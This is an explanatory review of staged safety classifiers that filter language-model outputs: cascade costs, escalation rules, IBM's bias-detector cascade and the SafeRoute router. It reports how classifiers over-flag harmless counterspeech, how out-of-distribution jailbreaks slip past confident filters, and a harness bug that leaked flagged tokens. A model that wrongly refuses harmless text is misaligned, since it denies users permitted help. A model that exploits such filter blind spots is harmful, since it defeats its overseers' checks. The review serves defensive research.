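# Cascaded and layered safety classifiers for filtering large language model outputs

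## How a staged safety filter works and what it costs

A safety classifier is a program that judges whether a piece of text, such as a user's request or a language model's reply, is harmful. Companies that run chatbots put these classifiers around their models because training a model to refuse is not enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model past its safeguards. When the classifier flags a reply, the software around the model withholds it, cuts it short or shows a refusal instead. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models, usually called guard models, that are fine-tuned to give a label or a probability of harm.

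A good guard model is expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that checking every interaction could double the cost if the guard is about as capable as the model it protects. Smaller guards are cheaper, but the classifiers that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, criticize always-on guard models because almost all of that money goes toward checking harmless text. The common remedy is to run a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on the small part that the cheap one passes along.

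### Before, during or after the reply

A filter can first check the prompt, before the model has produced anything. Blocking a prompt at this stage avoids generating a reply nobody will see. But a prompt that looks harmless can still draw out a harmful answer, so many systems check the reply as well. The easiest way is to wait until the reply is complete, so that the classifier can use the whole text. But chat services stream their replies, so the user reads each token (a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, points out that a verdict after the last token comes too late, because the user has already read the text. The operator could hold the reply until the check finishes, but then the user would have to wait for the whole reply before seeing any of it.

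Checking during generation avoids this problem, but the operator then has to decide how often to check. A check on the finished reply calls the guard once, while a token-by-token check calls it once per token, often on half-finished phrases. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it at the end of each sentence. A small buffer holds the sentence back while the guard checks it and the main model writes the next one, so the user sees the text about one sentence late. Across five test sets, the system flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point.

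A guard that runs alongside the model also has to keep up with it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this by dividing the time the guard needs for one decision by the time the model needs for one token. If the ratio is above 1, some text reaches the user before the guard has checked it. Even a fast guard can fail if the software around it has a bug. Sharma and colleagues report that one participant in Anthropic's tests seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question, until the team traced it to an error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

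### Cascades, layers and escalation

A layered filter, one of two basic ways to combine detectors, runs several of them on all the traffic, and any one can block. The operator therefore pays to run every detector every time. Anthropic's first system worked like this, with one classifier on the prompt and another on the reply. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next.

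A cascade runs its detectors in order of how much computation they need, starting with the least, and each later detector runs only on what the previous one passes to it. *PGuard* describes an optional cascade in which a small module attached to the main model scores every token, and only flagged content goes to a separate guard model that reasons about the case. The module needs little computation because it reuses values the main model has already computed, as Anthropic's activation probes also do. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time. Passing an item to the next stage is called escalation, and the escalation rate is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on.

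The Alibaba cascade uses one-sided escalation, in which the first stage, which uses less compute, sends only the outputs it flags as harmful to the second stage. Outputs it labels harmless go straight to the user, so even a very accurate second stage can't catch harmful outputs that the first stage misses.

Two-sided escalation sends cases for further checking when the lightweight first stage is likely to be wrong, whichever label it gave them. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the first detector's score. Requests below the lower threshold count as harmless, those above the upper one count as harmful, and a large language model decides the rest. Oldfield and colleagues use a symmetrical version, in which the detector stops as soon as its probability of harm falls outside a middle band, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and otherwise does more computation. Two-sided escalation avoids the extra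 computation on blatant harm and rechecks some harmful items that the first stage would have missed, but a harmful item with a very low score still gets through. SafeRoute, which has its own section below, trains a separate model to pick the cases worth escalating.

### From face detection to language models

Cascades are older than guard models, and the one-sided kind has a well-known ancestor in face detection. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) aimed to find faces at 15 frames per second on an ordinary desktop processor of the time. Their program moved a small window over the image and tested each position for a face. A typical image has about 50,000 such windows and at most a few dozen faces, according to Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. A very simple classifier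 cannot separate faces from everything else with few errors, but if many false alarms are allowed, it can catch almost every face and still rule out a large part of the image.

The first stage used two simple brightness comparisons, which took about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones set its threshold low enough to keep every face in a validation set, which meant also keeping 40% of the non-faces. Windows that passed went to a slightly more complex classifier, and so on through 38 stages, while a window rejected at any stage was discarded. The full cascade had over 6,000 features, but it computed an average of only about 10 per window on a difficult test set of 75 million windows. In a later journal article, Viola and Jones compared a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers of 20 features each. Accuracy was about the same, and the cascade was almost ten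 times faster.

Cascades of language models tend instead to escalate a question when the answer seems unreliable. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent each question to a cheap model, used a small scoring model to estimate whether the answer was reliable, and moved on to a more expensive model only if the score was too low. In one task, the system read financial headlines and identified which way the gold price was going. It accepted an answer from GPT-J, a small, cheap model, if the answer scored above 0.96. If not, it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything, and accuracy went up by 1.5%. Accuracy could rise because the cheap models are sometimes right where GPT-4 is wrong. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 made a mistake and GPT-J had the correct answer.

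Harmful outputs are rare in safety filtering, as faces are in face detection, and the more compute-intensive model makes mistakes, as it does in question answering. Both facts affect what a cascade can achieve.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange (a prompt together with its reply) and the expensive one costs c₂. Every exchange goes through the cheap classifier, so every exchange costs at least c₁. A share e of them, the escalation rate, goes through the expensive classifier too and costs c₂ more. The expected cost per exchange is therefore

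c₁ + e × c₂

Viola and Jones give a general formula for a cascade with any number of stages, in which each stage adds its own compute multiplied by the pass rates of all earlier stages. A two-stage cascade uses less compute than running the second classifier on every output as long as e, the fraction of outputs passed to the second stage, is below 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute each stage uses per output.

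*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a cascade whose first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the formula gives a total cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. Because so little traffic is escalated, most of the cost comes from the first stage, and the obvious way to save more is to make that stage cheaper.

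The formula gives an average and assumes that escalated exchanges are about as long as the rest. If they are twice as long, the second term roughly doubles. An average also doesn't show how long individual people wait, since the expensive stage delays only those whose exchanges it checks.

### Counting the errors

A classifier typically gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a threshold that the operator sets. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, and recall is the share that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

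Precision and F1 are easy to misread because they depend on how common harm is. Suppose a hypothetical large classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a million exchanges of which 1,000 are harmful, it would catch 950 harmful exchanges and flag 4,995 harmless ones. Only 16% of its flags would be right, and its F1 would be 0.27. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless items, its F1 would be 0.97. Test sets can be much closer to an even split than to real traffic. For example, the jailbreak collection that Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) assembled from nine public sources in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* is 55% malicious.

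Checking a streamed reply repeatedly increases the false positive rate per reply, because each check can produce a false alarm and one is enough to cut the reply off. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, an open guard model built to judge finished replies. It had an F1 of 95.3% on the finished replies in their test set, but when it judged the same kind of reply sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.39% of the safe ones at least once.

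### A worked example

A small classifier can screen every exchange before the large one. In this example, it has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it uses 0.05 units of compute per exchange, compared with 1 for the large classifier. Out of the million exchanges, it flags 980 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones. A one-sided cascade escalates only these 50,930 exchanges, about 5.1% of traffic, to the large classifier. The average compute per exchange is 0.05 + 0.051 × 1, or about 0.10 units, which is about a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything.

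The cascade's error rates depend on whether the two classifiers make mistakes on the same items, which these numbers don't show. If their errors are independent, the large classifier catches 95% of the 980 harmful exchanges that reach it, or 931, for an overall recall of 93.1%. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 49,950 harmless ones, about 250. Compared with the large classifier alone, the cascade catches 19 fewer harmful exchanges and makes 95% fewer wrongful blocks.

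Suppose instead that the small classifier also flags every harmless exchange that the large one flags. All 4,995 are then escalated and blocked. The cascade still saves 90% of the compute, but it produces as many wrongful refusals as the large classifier would alone.

The same two classifiers can also form a layered filter, where both check every exchange and either can block it. If their errors are independent, both miss a harmful exchange 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the time, so recall rises to 99.9%. Their false alarms also add up, so the filter blocks about 5.5% of harmless traffic, or nearly 55,000 exchanges.

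| Arrangement | Harmful caught (of 1,000) | Harmless blocked (of 999,000) | Precision | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier alone | 950 | 4,995 | 16.0% | 1.00 |
| Cheap classifier alone | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 0.05 |
| One-sided cascade, independent errors | 931 | about 250 | 78.8% | 0.10 |
| One-sided cascade, false positives overlap fully | 931 | 4,995 | 15.7% | 0.10 |
| Layered filter, independent errors | 999 | about 54,700 | 1.8% | 1.05 |

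Overlap between the classifiers' errors affects the two designs differently. In the cascade, it mainly changes the number of false positives. Recall stays between 93% and 95% because the first-stage classifier misses so little. In the layered filter, overlap mainly changes how many harmful exchanges get through, which can be anywhere from 0 to 20, while the share of harmless traffic blocked stays between 5.0% and 5.5%. The layered filter's 99.9% recall assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent, which is optimistic because attackers look for a prompt that gets past both.

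Assuming independence is optimistic for the cascade too, because two classifiers trained on similar data tend to misjudge the same texts, such as an innocent chemistry question full of alarming words. Viola and Jones calculate a cascade's detection and false positive rates by multiplying the rates of its stages, but they allow for this overlap by measuring each stage on the examples that reach it, which are harder than average. In the worked example, the large classifier's false positive rate on the escalated harmless exchanges is 0.5% if the two classifiers' errors are independent and 10% if they overlap fully. The operator has to test the large classifier on what the small one escalates, because a rate measured on general traffic doesn't show which case applies.

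Some evidence suggests that the errors of very different detectors overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers had tried to break the safeguards. Scores from an activation probe and a guard model agreed less closely than scores from two guard models, and averaging the probe with a guard model stopped more attacks than averaging the two guard models. Majhi and colleagues found an overlap of only 23% between the errors of a classifier based on word frequencies and those of a small neural network. A second stage can always save money, but whether it also removes mistakes depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the first.

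### When confidence is a good guide to escalation

The example also shows why one-sided escalation suits rare harm. About one in 52 of the exchanges that the first classifier flags is harmful, compared with 20 of the 949,070 that it lets through, or about one in 47,000. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, running the large classifier on all of the exchanges let through would catch 19 of those 20 but block some 4,700 harmless ones. Two-sided escalation is only worth it if the first classifier's score is a reasonably good guide to which exchanges are the harmful 20.

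The usual hint is confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is good enough. They take two finished classifiers and look for the rule that makes the fewest errors while escalating at most a given share of inputs. This is equivalent to putting a price c on each escalation. The best possible rule then escalates an input when

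P(large model is right) − P(cheap model is right) > c

where both probabilities are for that particular input. So it escalates when the expected drop in errors is worth the price. A confidence rule looks at only half of this. It escalates whenever the cheap model is likely to be wrong, without regard to whether the large model would do any better.

For example, the small and large models might each have a 60% chance of being right on one input, while on a second input the small model has an 80% chance and the large model 99%. The confidence rule escalates the first input first, although the large model is no more likely to get it right, and may never escalate the second.

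Using the small model's confidence gives the same results as the best rule only when ranking inputs by that model's chance of being right puts them in the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the large model. This happens, for instance, when the large model is equally accurate on every input. An older result, Chow's rule, for classifiers that may decline to answer, covers the special case where whatever takes over is always right. The condition concerns the small model's true chance of being right, but a real cascade has only the model's own estimate of it.

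Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which confidence fails, and they tested each on image classifiers. The first is when the second model is a specialist. They paired a general image classifier with a larger one trained mostly on dogs, and the confidence rule kept sending the larger one pictures of other things. The second is label noise. When they gave random labels to some classes in the training data, both models could only guess on those classes, and the confidence rule sent those images to the second model with no benefit. The third is a shift between training and test data. They trained both models with few examples of some classes and tested them on equal numbers of all classes, and confidence failed to pick out the rare classes on which the larger model was better.

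All three have counterparts in safety filtering. A guard model trained on chemical weapons is a specialist. Text that human annotators disagree on is noisy, and a bigger model may do no better with it. Distribution shift is probably the most serious of the three, because attackers keep coming up with prompts unlike anything in the training data. When Majhi and colleagues tested word-frequency classifiers on attacks from sources held out of training, the classifiers labeled 72% of the attacks "benign" with high confidence, so those attacks never reached the next stage. Two-sided escalation did not help, because it passes on only the cases where the classifier's confidence is low.

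The theory also explains why escalating more inputs does not always help, even if the large model costs nothing to run. The cheap model is more reliable on some inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that escalating more requests past a certain rate raised the error of their cyberattack detectors, although their error bars are wide.

The theory counts every error the same, but a safety filter must weight a missed weapons recipe differently from a refused homework question. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider the extension to unequal weights straightforward. To address the failures, they propose training a small extra network to predict, from the smaller model's output, where the large model will do better. This network beat plain confidence in all three situations. It can also overfit. In one experiment with dog images, it did well on its training data but poorly on new images, despite having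 only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. If the smaller model's output reveals no pattern in the large model's mistakes, the extra network performs much the same as the confidence rule.

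## IBM's two-model detector for biased text

IBM Research built a library of small classifiers, called detectors, to check what language models write. Several of them ran in an internal laboratory where more than 25,000 users could try out prompts. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, report that the implicit hate detector often flagged innocuous text there. Nagireddy, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *When in Doubt, Cascade*, explain why and describe two remedies: a new training set and a one-sided cascade of two equally small models. They released the paper as a preprint in July 2024 and published it at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in October 2025.

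The detector looks for social bias, which is unfair discrimination for or against a person or group. Biased text may contain no rude words, as when someone refuses to hire a babysitter because of facial scars. The detector is a version of BERT, an older kind of language model that reads and labels text but does not write it. It has about 110 million parameters, while the guard models the team compared it with have 7 or 8 billion. The team fine-tuned it on 27,113 examples from four datasets that people had written or labeled.

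The detector had an F1 score of 0.80 on remarks about identity groups and 0.99 on a set of online comments. The second score does not measure false positives, because the team had kept only comments that seemed hateful, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 1. A set of old newsgroup posts, all harmless, was a better test for them. The detector labeled 67.6% of the posts correctly, so it flagged about a third.

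The detector made errors on replies from Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, because it reacted to stereotypes and missed that the replies were rejecting them. Many of the replies opened with "It is not accurate to say that" and then repeated a stereotype. The team had first suspected that the training text, mostly written by people, was too unlike the output of a language model. Three of the authors labeled Llama 2 replies and blamed the long, evasive answers, but the team then found the better explanation, the rejected stereotypes, in a paper from Stanford.

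### Using a stereotype and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. Similarly, a person who writes that pagans are superficial uses a stereotype, while a person who writes that it is unfair to call pagans superficial only mentions it. Counterspeech, which challenges hateful or false claims, contains many mentions because it often has to repeat a claim to answer it.

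Gligorić and colleagues collected hateful and false statements together with replies to them. They asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it, and separately whether the text was itself hateful or false. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as uses, and it labeled 8.89% of the replies to hate speech as hateful. The two errors tended to occur together. Across hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies it had misclassified as uses, but only 4.54% of the others. For hate speech alone the gap was smaller, 12.5% against 6.9%, and could easily be due to chance.

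When the prompt explained the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, the false positive rate on replies to hate speech fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. IBM wanted a model that could make the same distinction and was small enough to run without a graphics processor. A classifier like BERT can't follow such instructions, so it has to learn the distinction from examples.

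Commercial moderation services have the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them and sorted 928 false positives by hand. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and descriptive statements that named a group made up another 9% to 35%. Confusing mention with use is therefore only one of several causes of false alarms in these services. It may matter more for a chatbot, which gets asked about stereotypes and tends to answer by repeating and rejecting them.

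### Training pairs from a taxonomy

Labeled examples of mentions were scarce, so Nagireddy and colleagues generated them with Mixtral. They chose an open model because the terms of proprietary models often forbid training other models on their output. They first prompted Mixtral for a high-level taxonomy of bias, listing groups and the stereotypes about them, then included the result in a second prompt and had Mixtral continue it. Both times, Mixtral used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token.

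The finished taxonomy groups 53 specific biases under 12 headings, such as gender bias, ageism and classism. Some of it is untidy. Transphobia and antisemitism each appear under two headings, and one entry, "climate change denial", is not a prejudice against any group.

For each of the 53 entries, the team repeatedly asked Mixtral for batches of paired statements. Each pair had to include a harmful statement containing a stereotype about the group and a benign statement containing none. Because both statements in this contrastive data concern the same group, a classifier can't tell them apart by the group's name. Some later systems start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content, instead of a taxonomy.

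Mixtral generated the pairs by sampling from likely tokens, because greedy decoding would have produced the same batch every time. The temperature was 0.7, which favors more probable tokens. Top-k limited sampling to the 100 most probable tokens, and top-p narrowed those to the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Each call could produce up to 1,024 tokens.

Mixtral generated just under a million pairs, or nearly two million statements, in about a day. The team removed duplicates, leaving just over 300,000 statements. About five out of six had been repeats, which is not very surprising, since an average of nearly 19,000 pairs per bias came from the same prompt. The team used 189,669 of the remaining statements for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. It planned to release the dataset.

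The paper's examples make it doubtful that the pairs map precisely onto use and mention, as Nagireddy and colleagues claim. In one pair, the biased statement is that pagans are superficial and materialistic. The unbiased statement is that pagans have different values and some emphasize spiritual growth, which doesn't mention the stereotype. Another pair comes closer, since its unbiased statement is that some Romani people may practice fortune telling while others have different occupations. But the prompt asked for statements without stereotypes, and quoting a stereotype to reject it would break that rule. The classifier may have learned mainly that fair, qualified statements about a group are harmless, which is useful but not quite what it needed to learn, given the Llama 2 replies.

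### Two models in sequence

The team fine-tuned a second copy of BERT on the synthetic statements alone and placed it behind the original detector. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The original detector reads the text. If it finds no bias, the text passes and the process ends.
2. If it finds bias, the second model reads the text and labels it "use" or "mention".
3. "Use" means that the cascade labels the text biased, and "mention" means that it labels the text unbiased.

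The team hoped the original detector would contribute what it had learned from human-written data and the second model would remove the false alarms on mentions.

The second model can also run alone, because its "use" label stands for biased text and its "mention" label for unbiased text. The most useful comparison for judging the cascade is with the second model alone, since it shows what the original detector adds.

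### Two tests on counterspeech

To test the detectors, the team combined two public datasets of hate speech and counter-narratives, which are calm, factual replies to hateful statements. They treated every hateful statement as biased and every reply as unbiased. The smaller dataset has 195 pairs, with replies written by an expert. The larger one, Multi-Target CONAN, has 5,003 pairs. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues introduced it in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (2021).

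Fanton and colleagues started with 880 pairs from 20 experts at two charities that respond to online hate. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on these pairs and had it write new ones. After two weeks of training, three student interns accepted, corrected or rejected each new pair. The corrected pairs went into GPT-2's training data for the next round.

Together the datasets contain 10,396 texts, half of them hateful. Nagireddy and colleagues also compared their detectors with the GPT models on 180 texts that Gligorić and colleagues had used. The table shows the results for the main detectors. The average error is the mean of the false positive and false negative rates.

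| Detector | Parameters | False positives, large test | False negatives, large test | Average error, large test | Average error, small test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 110 million | 82.40% | 4.96% | 43.68% | 54.44% |
| Synthetic-data model alone | 110 million | 36.63% | 4.10% | 20.36% | 28.89% |
| Cascade of the two | 2 × 110 million | 32.69% | 8.31% | 20.50% | 32.78% |
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | 9.27% | 5.44% | 7.36% | 16.11% |
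| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 1.83% | 16.62% | 9.22% | 15.56% |

One figure in this table differs from the preprint, which gives the cascade an average error of 19.84% on the large test. The mean of 32.69 and 8.31 is 20.50, so at least one of the three printed numbers is wrong. The cascade would be slightly better than the synthetic-data model alone at 19.84%, but is slightly worse at 20.50%.

### Where the improvement came from

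Nagireddy and colleagues report as their main result that the false positive rate fell from just over 82% to 33%, with minimal impact on the false negative rate. The false positive figures are right, but almost all of the drop comes from the new training data. Replacing the original detector with the model trained on synthetic data lowers the false positive rate by about 46 percentage points. Running the original detector before the new model lowers it by another 4 points.

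Those last 4 points also come with more missed hateful statements. The cascade flags a text only when both models flag it, so it misses everything that either of them misses. Compared with the synthetic-data model alone, it wrongly flags about 205 fewer replies out of 5,198 but misses about 219 more hateful statements. Compared with the original detector, it misses about 432 hateful statements instead of 258, which hardly seems a minimal increase.

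The cascade might still be useful to an operator who cares more about false alarms than about misses. But raising the threshold of the synthetic-data model would also reduce false alarms and increase misses, without a second model. Nagireddy and colleagues do not report results at different thresholds, so it isn't clear that the cascade does better than this simpler change.

Part of the trouble is that the original detector is a poor check on the synthetic-data model's false alarms. It flags 82% of all the counterspeech replies, and about 89% of those that the synthetic-data model wrongly flags.

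On the small test, the cascade does clearly worse. Judging from the rates, the 180 texts appear to be 90 hateful statements and 90 replies. Adding the original detector reduces false alarms from 31 to 29 but increases misses from 21 to 30. These counts are uncertain with so few texts, but the cascade also does worse on the large test's corrected average.

The team also built a faster pair of models with 39 million parameters each. On the large test, the cascade again had a slightly higher average error than the synthetic-data model alone, 21.97% against 21.62%. But when the second model was trained on only 1,050 synthetic examples, the cascade lowered the average error on that test from 26.34% to about 24.4%. A weak second model apparently benefits more from being paired with another model, although the small test again gave the opposite result.

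The model trained on 1,050 synthetic examples is also the best evidence that the synthetic data is useful. It wrongly flagged 43.31% of the replies on the large test and missed 9.37% of the hateful statements. The original detector, trained on about 26 times as many human-written examples, wrongly flagged nearly twice as many replies. When the team trained one model on both sets, the false positive rate was still 70.55%, apparently because the human-written examples greatly outnumbered the synthetic ones.

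Nagireddy and colleagues omit an obvious experiment, which is to train a single model on all the human-written and synthetic data. This would show whether the two sources complement each other without a cascade. They suggest, as future work, a single model with several outputs that could replace the pair.

### Small models and little skipped work

The cascade takes much less compute than a large guard model, as the paper claims, but little of the saving comes from running the second stage on only part of the text. On the large test, the original detector flags 82.40% of the replies and 95.04% of the hateful statements. The test contains equal numbers of each, so about 89% of it reaches the second model. In the version with smaller models, 97% does.

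The two stages are the same size, so the cascade can never use less compute than the second stage alone. By the formula in the previous section, the cascade uses about 1.89 units of compute per text on this test, compared with 1 unit for the synthetic-data model. Even if the original detector flagged only a third of ordinary text, as it did with the newsgroup posts, the cascade would use about 1.3 units.

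Running the synthetic-data model first would reduce the compute from 1.89 to 1.66 units, because it flags about 66% of the test texts and the other model would run only on those. The labels would stay the same, since the cascade flags a text only if both models do.

Most texts pass through both models, but the models are so small that the cascade still uses roughly a thirtieth as many parameters per text as the first Llama Guard. Nagireddy and colleagues report that it processed the 180 texts in under a minute on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, and could also run on an ordinary processor in a few hours. On the large test, the Llama Guard models took several hours on an A100. The paper does not give the cascade's time on that test, so the two speeds are hard to compare directly.

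### When biased text is rare

If only 1% of a chatbot's replies were biased, instead of half as in the test, the cascade would catch about 92 of the 100 biased replies in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 3,236 others. Roughly 3% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, its false positive rate would have to be under 1%.

This calculation assumes that harmless replies are as hard to classify as those in the test, which all respond to hate speech. Most chatbot replies have nothing to do with stereotypes, and the cascade would presumably flag a smaller share of them, but Nagireddy and colleagues did not test it on everyday replies.

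The test also differs from the problem that led to the work. The detector had failed on long, careful answers from Llama 2, while the pairs in Multi-Target CONAN are short. Those that Fanton's reviewers accepted without changes averaged about 31 tokens for the statement and reply together. The reviewers found many of these formulaic, with replies such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". A reply like this rejects a stereotype without repeating it, so it doesn't really test whether a detector can recognize a mention. Nagireddy and colleagues do not report how the new models handle the Llama 2 replies that the old one got wrong.

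### Other errors in the results

The preprint's results for ToxiGen-HateBERT, an existing hate speech classifier, contain another mistake. On the large test, the table lists the false positive and false negative rates as 45.29% each, but gives their average as 26.39%. If the false positive rate and the average are correct, the false negative rate should be 7.49%, and someone probably copied the false positive rate into the false negative column.

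Conflicting results for the same classifier also cast doubt on the small test. Nagireddy and colleagues at IBM report a false positive rate of 53.33% and a false negative rate of 12.22%. Gligorić and colleagues at Stanford report 24.44% and 77.78% on what the IBM paper describes as the same 180 texts. Such a large difference suggests that the two teams set up the classifier differently or used slightly different sets of texts. The GPT scores in the IBM table come from the Stanford paper, so comparisons between them and IBM's own measurements need some caution.

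The claim that both Llama Guard models beat GPT-4 by a significant margin on the small test also conflicts with the table, where GPT-4 has the lowest average error, 14.44%. The claim may refer to false positive rates, since Llama Guard 2's is half of GPT-4's.

### The comparison with Llama Guard

Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 are early guard models from Meta. Llama Guard had lower false positive and false negative rates than the IBM cascade on both tests. Nagireddy and colleagues instead stress that all of their detectors missed less hate speech than Llama Guard 2 did. That is true of the large test, where the cascade missed 8.31% and Llama Guard 2 missed 16.62%. On the small test, however, the cascade missed 33.33% and Llama Guard 2 missed 26.67%.

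The tests probably suit Llama Guard, because much of the hate speech in them is blatant. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guard models miss subtle social bias. A detector trained specifically on bias might do better with a sentence like the one about the babysitter, but the IBM tests contain too little text of this kind to show whether it would.

The results are also dated, and one version of Llama Guard can perform very differently from the next. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the first three versions flagged 4.2%, 6.1% and 42.6% of the same English prompts asking for misinformation. Newer versions still have trouble judging a speaker's intention. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes reclaim, or use among themselves without hostility. For two of the three slurs, it flagged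 a large share of the uses that human annotators judged to be reclaimed. In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) also say that existing bias classifiers are weak at judging intention, and their own detector reasons about a text before classifying it.

Nagireddy and colleagues propose using Llama Guard differently, as the second stage of a "confident-cascade". A small detector would process every text first, and conformal prediction would give each text a set of possible labels instead of a single one. These sets contain the right label at a rate fixed in advance, provided that new texts resemble those used for calibration. A set containing both "biased" and "unbiased" would indicate an uncertain prediction, and only those texts would go to Llama Guard.

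This would be two-sided escalation, and unlike the cascade that IBM tested, it could greatly reduce the larger model's workload. Achintalwar and colleagues tested the first half of the idea, abstaining on unclear texts, with the implicit-hate detector. Its F1 score on the remaining texts rose by 3%. They also found that several IBM detectors made confident mistakes on text unlike their training data, usually by labeling harmless text as harmful. The confident-cascade would not send those mistakes to Llama Guard.

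## SafeRoute: sending hard cases to a larger guard model

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a separate network, called a router, to find the texts that a small guard model would get wrong and a larger one would get right. IBM's proposed confident-cascade would instead send a text to the larger model whenever the small detector had low confidence. But a text that is hard for the small model may well be hard for the large one too, which would make the second check useless. The team, mostly from the Korean university KAIST, published the method at a conference in July 2025. On 1 December 2026 it released a corrected version with new results, after an outside reader reported an error in the code.

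In one example from the paper, a user asks for the fastest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the chatbot suggests a closet or a dumpster. Llama-Guard-3-1B, Meta's 1-billion-parameter guard model, labels this exchange harmful, while the 8-billion-parameter version correctly labels it safe. SafeRoute should send exchanges like this to the larger model and leave the rest to the smaller one.

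### How much the larger model can fix

On the test exchanges of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts and replies labeled for harm, the 1B model has an F1 score of 0.670 and the 8B model 0.709. A perfect router, which escalates an exchange only if the 1B model is wrong and the 8B model is right, would score 0.815 and use the 8B model on 5.27% of the exchanges.

A mixture of the two models can do much better than the larger one alone because the models make some different errors. The published precision and recall imply that the 1B model makes 184 errors on the 1,689 exchanges. The 8B model gets 89 of those 184 exchanges right and the other 95 wrong, and it also makes 49 errors on exchanges that the 1B model gets right. Replacing the 1B model with the 8B model therefore fixes 89 errors but adds 49, while a perfect router fixes the 89 without adding any.

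The calculation also shows that more than half of the 1B model's errors would remain with any router for this pair of models, because the 8B model makes them too.

The choice of large model matters a lot. Lee and colleagues also paired the 1B model with IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B. The 1B model makes about 345 errors on the WildGuardMix test prompts without replies. By the same kind of calculation, Meta's 8B model is right in about 130 of those cases and IBM's in about 240. The IBM model has a very different balance of errors, since it catches 92.2% of the harmful prompts and Meta's 8B model catches only 65.3%.

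### Training the router

The team ran both guard models on labeled training examples from WildGuardMix and gave each example a second label, t, for the router to learn:

t = 1 if the large model is right and the small model is wrong

t = 0 otherwise

SafeRoute's label t is 0 when both models are right, when both are wrong, and when only the small one is right. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a similar rule on images but labeled the last case −1 to show that escalating would cause an error. SafeRoute gives this case the same label as any other text that should stay with the small model.

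Few examples have t = 1, so the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, to write seven paraphrases of every example. The team then labeled each paraphrase by running both guard models on it, because rewording a text can change which model classifies it correctly. Each training batch of 512 examples contained roughly equal numbers with t = 1 and t = 0.

The router doesn't read the text itself. As the small model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called features, for every token. The router takes the last layer's features for the last token, which the small model also uses for its own verdict. The features are therefore already there, and the router adds very little computation. The team left the small model unchanged and trained only the router, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss:

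−[t × log f + (1 − t) × log(1 − f)]

Here f is the router's estimated probability that t = 1, and the loss is large when the router assigns high probability to the wrong label. If f is above a threshold, the large model classifies the text. Otherwise, the system uses the small model's classification.

The router is a three-layer Bayesian neural network, so training gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single one. To save time, the router draws one set of weights at random for each decision. A text close to the threshold could therefore go to the large model on one run and stay with the small one on the next.

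Lee and colleagues checked several of these choices by retraining the router without them. Taking the features from ModernBERT, a separate language model, led to severe overfitting, presumably because those features contain no information about where the guard model tends to fail. Adding one paraphrase per example helped, but adding more made little further difference, so most of the seven were probably unnecessary.

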